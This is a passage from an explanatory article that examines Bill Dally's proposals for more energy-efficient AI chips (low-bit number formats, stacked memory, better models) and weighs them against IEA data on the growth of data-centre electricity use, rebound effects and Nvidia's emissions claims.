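Dally uses a chart of his experimental AI chip's energy use to decide what to improve next. Arithmetic uses 47% of the energy, and numbers with fewer bits reduce both that and the energy used to move data. If halving the number of bits cuts the energy for arithmetic to a quarter and the rest to half, the chip needs 38% of the original energy, making it 2.6 times as efficient.

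A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which makes accuracy hard to maintain. Two techniques help, and Nvidia has already built both into NVFP4.

One technique is clipping. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Spreading 16 values (4 bits) over the whole range leaves gaps of 0.1. If the values cover only −0.2 to 0.2, and weights outside that range are rounded to the nearest end, the gaps shrink to 0.025. Getting gaps that small over the full range would take 64 values (6 bits). Clipping makes the few large weights less accurate, so the designer chooses the cutoff that minimizes the total error. Dally says that 4 bits with the best clipping are almost as good as 6 without it.

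The other is per-vector scaling. Engineers used to choose one scale for a whole layer, but NVFP4 has a separate 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, so the range can fit each small group. This adds half a bit per number, and Dally estimates that it gains roughly a whole bit of accuracy.

Logarithmic numbers are a more radical idea, which Nvidia has described in a patent application. The chip stores only the exponent of each number, in fractional steps, so that multiplication turns into addition:

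2^a × 2^b = 2^(a+b)

Accuracy also improves. With steps of a quarter, neighbouring values differ by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19, so rounding is off by at most about 9%. Dally puts the maximum error for other 4-bit formats at 13% for floating-point numbers and 33% for integers.

Adding logarithmic numbers is the hard part, because the chip has to convert them to ordinary numbers first. Dally's solution is to postpone most of the conversion. If the exponents go up in steps of an eighth, every product is a whole power of two times one of eight constants. The chip keeps a running sum for each constant and adds each product's power of two to the matching sum. It multiplies each sum by its constant only once, at the end, perhaps after 100,000 additions.

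Dally concedes that the idea has had little commercial success, because floating-point numbers are almost as good and engineers know them well. It also offers less as numbers get shorter. In Horowitz's table, an 8-bit multiplication takes about seven times the energy of an 8-bit addition. At 4 bits the ratio would be about three, if the energy of multiplication grows with the square of the numbers' length and the energy of addition grows in proportion to length.

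Dally said in Singapore that "you can go quite a bit less than four bits" in number formats, but that he could not discuss upcoming GPUs. He added that coding schemes can store a value in less than one bit on average. That would save energy on moving weights, though the chip would have to unpack them before calculating. He admitted that "some of the easy things have been mined", because the step from 32 bits to 16 was easy and the step after 4 will be harder. He still sees room for several more doublings of performance, and expects them to come from chip design, since each new manufacturing process brings a smaller gain than the last.

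### The test chip

Dally's best evidence that chips can still become more efficient is the Magnet prototype, which his laboratory built on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. It achieved 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt. His slides give 9 trillion for the H100 at 8 bits, though dividing that chip's peak rate by its 700 watts gives only 5.7 trillion. With per-vector scaling, Magnet ran BERT, a 2018 language model, with negligible loss of accuracy, and the scaling circuits added only 0.8% to the energy in a test at 0.67 volts.

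The chip set its record with half of its inputs set to zero and at 0.46 volts, the lowest voltage in its range. Lowering the voltage saves energy but slows the chip. Its clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, and if it runs at the lowest speed at the lowest voltage, it performed about 0.3 trillion operations a second on 3 milliwatts during the test. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so at the maximum of 1.05 volts the efficiency would drop to roughly 18 trillion operations per second per watt. That is two to three times the H100's figure, but for numbers half as long. The chip measures only 0.153 square millimetres.

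### Bringing the memory to the processor

Tiling reduces data movement within a chip. To shorten the distance data travels from DRAM, Dally wants to stack the DRAM directly on the GPU. He said at GTC that this could give ten times the bandwidth for the same power, which implies a tenth of the energy per bit.

A rival company, d-Matrix, has designed a chip on this principle, called Raptor, with DRAM beneath the processor. *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) describes it as the company's second generation. According to HotHardware, the connection between the DRAM and the processor takes about 0.37 pJ per bit. ServeTheHome reports that d-Matrix's figure for HBM is 2.4 pJ per bit, about 6.5 times as much.

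The H200's memory used 6.9 pJ per bit in total, so replacing only 2.4 pJ of that with 0.37 pJ would leave 4.9 pJ, a saving of about 30%, well short of a tenfold reduction. To get near a factor of ten, designers also have to shorten the wires inside the DRAM, for example by giving each small region of memory its own connection to the processor below. A reduction that large is possible in principle, because activating the memory cells takes only about 0.2 pJ per bit.

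Stacking has two further drawbacks. ServeTheHome notes that hundreds of watts of heat have to escape through a stack containing DRAM, which is sensitive to temperature. Memory capacity is also small. A Raptor card holds 32 gigabytes, compared with 192 for a B200. A model with 100 billion 4-bit weights needs at least 50 gigabytes, so it would have to span two Raptor cards.

Nvidia has so far taken smaller steps. In August 2026 it announced NVHBM, a version of high-bandwidth memory that puts the memory controller in the bottom layer of the stack instead of on the processor. The company promises up to 30% more bandwidth and 15% less power for the memory, which together would cut energy per bit by about 35%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reports that Nvidia offers it only to partners who design their own chips, but Nvidia plans to use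 the same technology in its future GPUs.

Nvidia has turned to SRAM for faster decode. It bought the assets of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025 and scheduled the resulting processor, the Groq 3 LPU, for the third quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research. StorageReview lists the LPU's memory as stacked SRAM, while the Rubin GPU still uses HBM.

Nvidia's first stacked GPU is due in 2028 with the Feynman generation. It will stack GPU dies, and heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* describes the memory as a custom form of HBM, so this is not yet the design that Dally proposes. The plan may also change. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, observed that Nvidia talked less about Feynman in 2026 than the year before and had quietly dropped another chip, Rubin CPX, within months of announcing it.

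## Can efficiency gains offset AI's growing demand for power?

So far, efficiency gains have offset only part of the growth in AI's demand for power, and Dally expects that demand to keep growing. In his 2024 workshop slides, he attributed the growth to larger models, wider use, and reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. According to the National Academies, he also said that new power supplies generally take longer to build in the United States than in some other countries, and that this threatens the country's lead in AI.

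### Ten million times the computing

By Dally's count, the computing needed to train a leading model rose ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. Over the same period the efficiency of Nvidia's chips rose 1,250-fold, mostly through shorter numbers and larger instructions. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of the change in energy:

10,000,000 / 1,250 = 8,000

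On these figures, training a leading model in 2024 took about 8,000 times as much energy as training AlexNet. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said that a single GPU had become 5,000 times as fast and that the remaining factor of 2,000 came from running many GPUs in parallel. Each GPU is also larger and draws about four times as much power as its 2012 predecessor, which gives the 8,000-fold increase in energy (2,000 × 4).

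Training AlexNet took about two weeks on two GPUs. If each GPU drew 250 watts, this used about 170 kilowatt-hours, and 8,000 times that is 1.3 gigawatt-hours.

The real increase in energy is probably larger. The 1,250-fold efficiency gain assumes 4-bit numbers and weights that are half zeros, which suits running a model better than training it. Dally told the workshop that precision is harder to reduce in training. With 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, the B200 reaches a quarter of its peak rate, so the efficiency gain falls to about 310-fold and the energy increase rises to 32,000-fold.

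Computing per training run grew 3.8-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.8-fold, so the energy per run roughly doubled every year. In total, computing grew by seven powers of ten, and efficiency gains offset about three of them. Dally's figures therefore support the weaker of his two wordings, that efficiency has "partially offset" demand.

The conclusion of his slides gives a much higher growth rate, with the computing needed for training rising 40-fold a year. This rate is for transformers, the network design behind today's language models. He puts growth before transformers at threefold a year. The 40-fold rate can't have lasted long, because at those two rates computing would grow ten-million-fold in 12 years only if the faster phase lasted little more than a year. Growth was probably so fast because the first transformers were small and quickly caught up with larger networks of other kinds.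 In Singapore in May 2026, Dally said the latest models took about ten times as much computing as those of about 2024, or roughly three times as much each year.

### What the next gains would cover

Dally forecasts that better sparsity, number formats and data movement will make hardware another 10 times more efficient, and that more efficient and specialised models will bring a gain of 10 to 100 times. He gives no dates. The table illustrates how many years of growth in training computing each gain would cover.

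| Efficiency gain | Growth of 3.8× a year | Growth of 40× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10× (hardware only) | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 100× (hardware and models, low end) | 3.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000× (hardware and models, high end) | 5.2 years | 1.9 years |

Even the high end would offset only a few years of growth at the slower rate. A tenfold hardware gain would also take about 3.9 years at the past rate of 1.8-fold a year, and computing would grow about 180-fold in that time. Dally told the workshop that the two largest sources of past gains, number formats and complex instructions, were largely exhausted.

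An audience member in Singapore doubted that the computing used to train AI models could grow another ten-million-fold in the next ten years. Dally replied that "if we can keep doubling our performance every GPU generation, we'll still get there." Doubling alone would not be enough. Nvidia's recent generations have come about two years apart, so ten years of doubling would make each GPU 32 times as fast. A training run would then need about 300,000 times as many GPUs as today. The last ten-million-fold increase needed only 2,000 times as many.

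### Why better models may not save energy

Most of the gain Dally forecasts comes from better models. One example he gives is Minitron, a method for making small language models out of large ones. Nvidia's researchers remove parts of a large model and train what is left to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. By his figures, a Minitron model with 8 billion weights needed 0.4 trillion tokens of training text, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, and scored 69.5 on general knowledge, compared with Llama 3's 65. Someone still has to train the large model first, so the method saves most when many people use the small one.

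Another example is Hymba, which changes how a model handles long inputs. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the computation for those comparisons. State-space models keep a running summary instead, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length, but the summary loses details. Hymba combines the two designs to get most of the saving while keeping the details.

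Dally estimates that AI software became more than 1,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024. In Singapore, he recalled that the image network GoogLeNet beat an earlier one, VGG, with about a tenth of the operations.

Yet the computing used to train a leading model rose ten-million-fold in those same years. A developer who finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the operations can train the same model with a tenth of the energy or a much stronger one with the same energy, and the leading developers have mostly chosen the stronger model.

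This weakens the forecast because the growth rate of 3.8-fold a year already reflects developers' improvements in model efficiency. Offsetting that growth with future model gains counts those gains twice, unless developers start to use them differently. If they don't, only the hardware row of the table applies, and the forecast gains offset less than two years of growth. Smaller models are more likely to save energy in everyday use, where a company can choose the cheapest model that does the job.

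### What has happened to electricity use

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The world used 28,600 TWh, 3% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the total.

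Data centres account for a much larger share of demand growth in some countries. US electricity demand rose by 2% in 2025, and the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes around half of that rise to data centres.

The IEA's spring report projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, and November's World Energy Outlook projected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the agency's forecast for total electricity demand that year as 33,600 TWh, so data centres would account for just under 3%. That is at the very bottom of the range Dally cited in 2022, when he gave estimates of between 3% and 13% by 2030, up from 1% in 2018. The top of that range would be about 4,400 TWh, nine times what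 data centres used in 2025.

Data centres' electricity use has grown far more slowly than the energy used by a leading training run. Dally's growth rate covers only the largest runs, while the IEA's totals cover everything data centres do, including storing files and streaming video. The chips in use are also less efficient on average than the newest ones. Axios' *Nvidia's race to outpace physics* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Hopper, the H100's generation, still made up about half of installed computing power in March 2026. If half of all operations run on old chips and half on chips ten times as efficient, average efficiency is only 1.8 times that of the old chips. At the workshop, Dally advised retiring outdated hardware.

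The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same length of time. Replacing every conventional internet search with such a query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres use.

But people are also moving to video generation, reasoning and agentic work, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. In Singapore, Dally described users who give a team of AI agents a problem and come back a day later for the answer. Unlike the number of searches people make, the amount of work they could give agents has no obvious limit.

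### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England used more coal after its steam engines became more efficient. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when extra use outweighs the savings from efficiency. Dally confirmed at the workshop that this was already happening in AI. Nvidia's head of sustainability, Josh Parker, told Axios that AI's total energy use was growing every year and that the company expected this to continue.

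Whether a rebound cancels the saving depends on how strongly use responds. Suppose that making computing g times as efficient raises its use by a factor of g^ε, where ε measures the strength of the response. Total energy then changes by a factor of

g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

If efficiency improves tenfold and ε is 0.5, use roughly triples and total energy falls by two-thirds. With the same gain, if ε is 1, use rises tenfold and total energy stays the same. If ε is 1.2, use rises 16-fold and total energy rises by 58%. The Jevons paradox requires ε to be greater than 1.

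The IEA's figures for 2025 appear to show this. If energy per task fell tenfold while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did about 15 times as much work, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.2. But that calculation attributes all the growth to efficiency. AI models also became more capable, and technology companies spent heavily on new data centres. Some of the extra demand would have come without the efficiency gains, so rising electricity use does not prove the paradox, and the true ε may be below 1.

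The rebound may also be weaker because efficiency encourages use mainly by lowering the price of computing, and electricity is only part of that price. If electricity made up 20% of the price and nothing else changed, a tenfold gain in energy efficiency would cut the price by just 18%. Customers would then have to use ten times as much computing to cancel the energy saving. This argument applies less to Nvidia's chips, because shorter numbers and larger instructions also let each chip do more work, which lowers the hardware cost per operation as well as the electricity cost.

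While electricity is scarce, greater efficiency neither lowers total power use nor raises it by much. A data centre with a 100-megawatt grid connection and more customers than it can serve will use all 100 megawatts however efficient its chips are, but better chips let it sell more computing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has written that energy "sets the ceiling on how much intelligence can be produced at all." Over a longer period, efficiency makes each megawatt worth more to its owner, which is a reason to build more power plants and grid connections. The IEA thinks shortages of chips and energy equipment make the fastest growth less likely in the near term, but that demand could be higher after 2030 as suppliers catch up.

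Dally's plan to stack memory on top of the GPU shows how designers use such a gain to increase performance rather than cut power. At GTC in March 2026, he said the result "winds up being the same power, but with way more performance," according to Computer Weekly. If the memory used a tenth of the energy per bit, a designer could cut the power of an H200's memory at full speed from 248 watts to 25, or keep the power the same and deliver data ten times as fast. Customers who run language models want faster memory because memory speed limits how quickly a model can produce its answer.

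Scarce power also affects where companies build. At the workshop, Dally recommended building in west Texas, where energy is cheap, because it is "easier to move the bits around than it is to move the watts around." This fits his advice not to move data inside a computer, because sending a user's question and a model's answer across a continent moves very few bits compared with the weights the GPU has to read for every token.

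### Emissions per petaflop and in total

Nvidia measures the climate effect of its products per unit of computing. According to the company's *Every Watt Counts* (2026), emissions from the use of its GPUs fell from 0.749 to 0.185 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per petaflop between its 2023 and 2026 fiscal years. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second. The company does not state which number format these operations use. If it used a shorter format for 2026 than for 2023, that change accounts for some of the drop.

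A fourfold cut per petaflop lowers total emissions only if customers buy less than four times as much computing, which seems very unlikely. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, half the time that Nvidia's comparison covers. In a letter in Nvidia's sustainability report for fiscal 2026, Huang wrote that demand for computing would continue to grow, "and so will the energy demand" (NVIDIA, 2026).

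Nvidia had a target for total emissions from its own operations, which fell by nearly 85% to 10,390 tonnes after accounting for the clean electricity it buys. Its products emit far more. LillyPod, a cluster that the drug company Eli Lilly built from just over 1,000 Nvidia GPUs, delivers about 9,000 petaflops. At 0.185 tonnes per petaflop, its emissions are about 1,700 tonnes. About six such clusters would match the emissions from all of Nvidia's operations, provided Nvidia counts petaflops the same way for LillyPod as it does in its per-petaflop emissions figure. Having met both targets early, Nvidia is leaving the Science Based Targets initiative, under which it had set them.

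Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA expects emissions from all data centres to rise by that amount. Their electricity use is expected to double, so the smaller rise in emissions implies that the electricity will become somewhat cleaner.

Nvidia now claims much larger efficiency gains than Dally did. It says its systems' inference per megawatt has risen a million-fold over six generations, 800 times the gain Dally reported for single chips. It also credits its new Rubin systems with up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of their predecessors, though its sustainability report gives a figure of up to 10 times. The 30-fold figure comes from Nvidia's own preview results and applies to a service that gives every user 160 tokens a second. At high speeds a system can batch fewer users together, so an older one may use far more energy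 per token. The gain is real for customers who need that speed but would be smaller at lower speeds.

### What efficiency has made possible

AI on its present scale would be close to impossible without the efficiency gains of the past decade. Training a leading 2024 model at AlexNet's efficiency would have taken about 1.7 TWh, which is a constant draw of nearly 800 megawatts over three months. The IEA estimates that the energy used per task fell tenfold in a year. If so, AI-focused data centres would have needed about ten times as much electricity to do their 2025 work with the previous year's methods.

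Not all of this counts as electricity saved, because most of the work would not have happened without the efficiency gains. Nobody would have built the power plants or paid the bills for it. The saving is clearest for tasks people would have done anyway, such as a fixed number of searches, and smallest for tasks that became affordable only because computing got cheaper.

According to NUS (2026), Dally thinks there is "still substantial room to do better" on energy efficiency. At the workshop, he suggested that researchers judge new AI methods by their efficiency as well as their accuracy. Tamar Eilam of IBM Research, who spoke on the same panel, agreed that engineers should keep reducing the energy that computing needs. But she did not think they could solve the Jevons paradox, which she considered a matter for government and policy.
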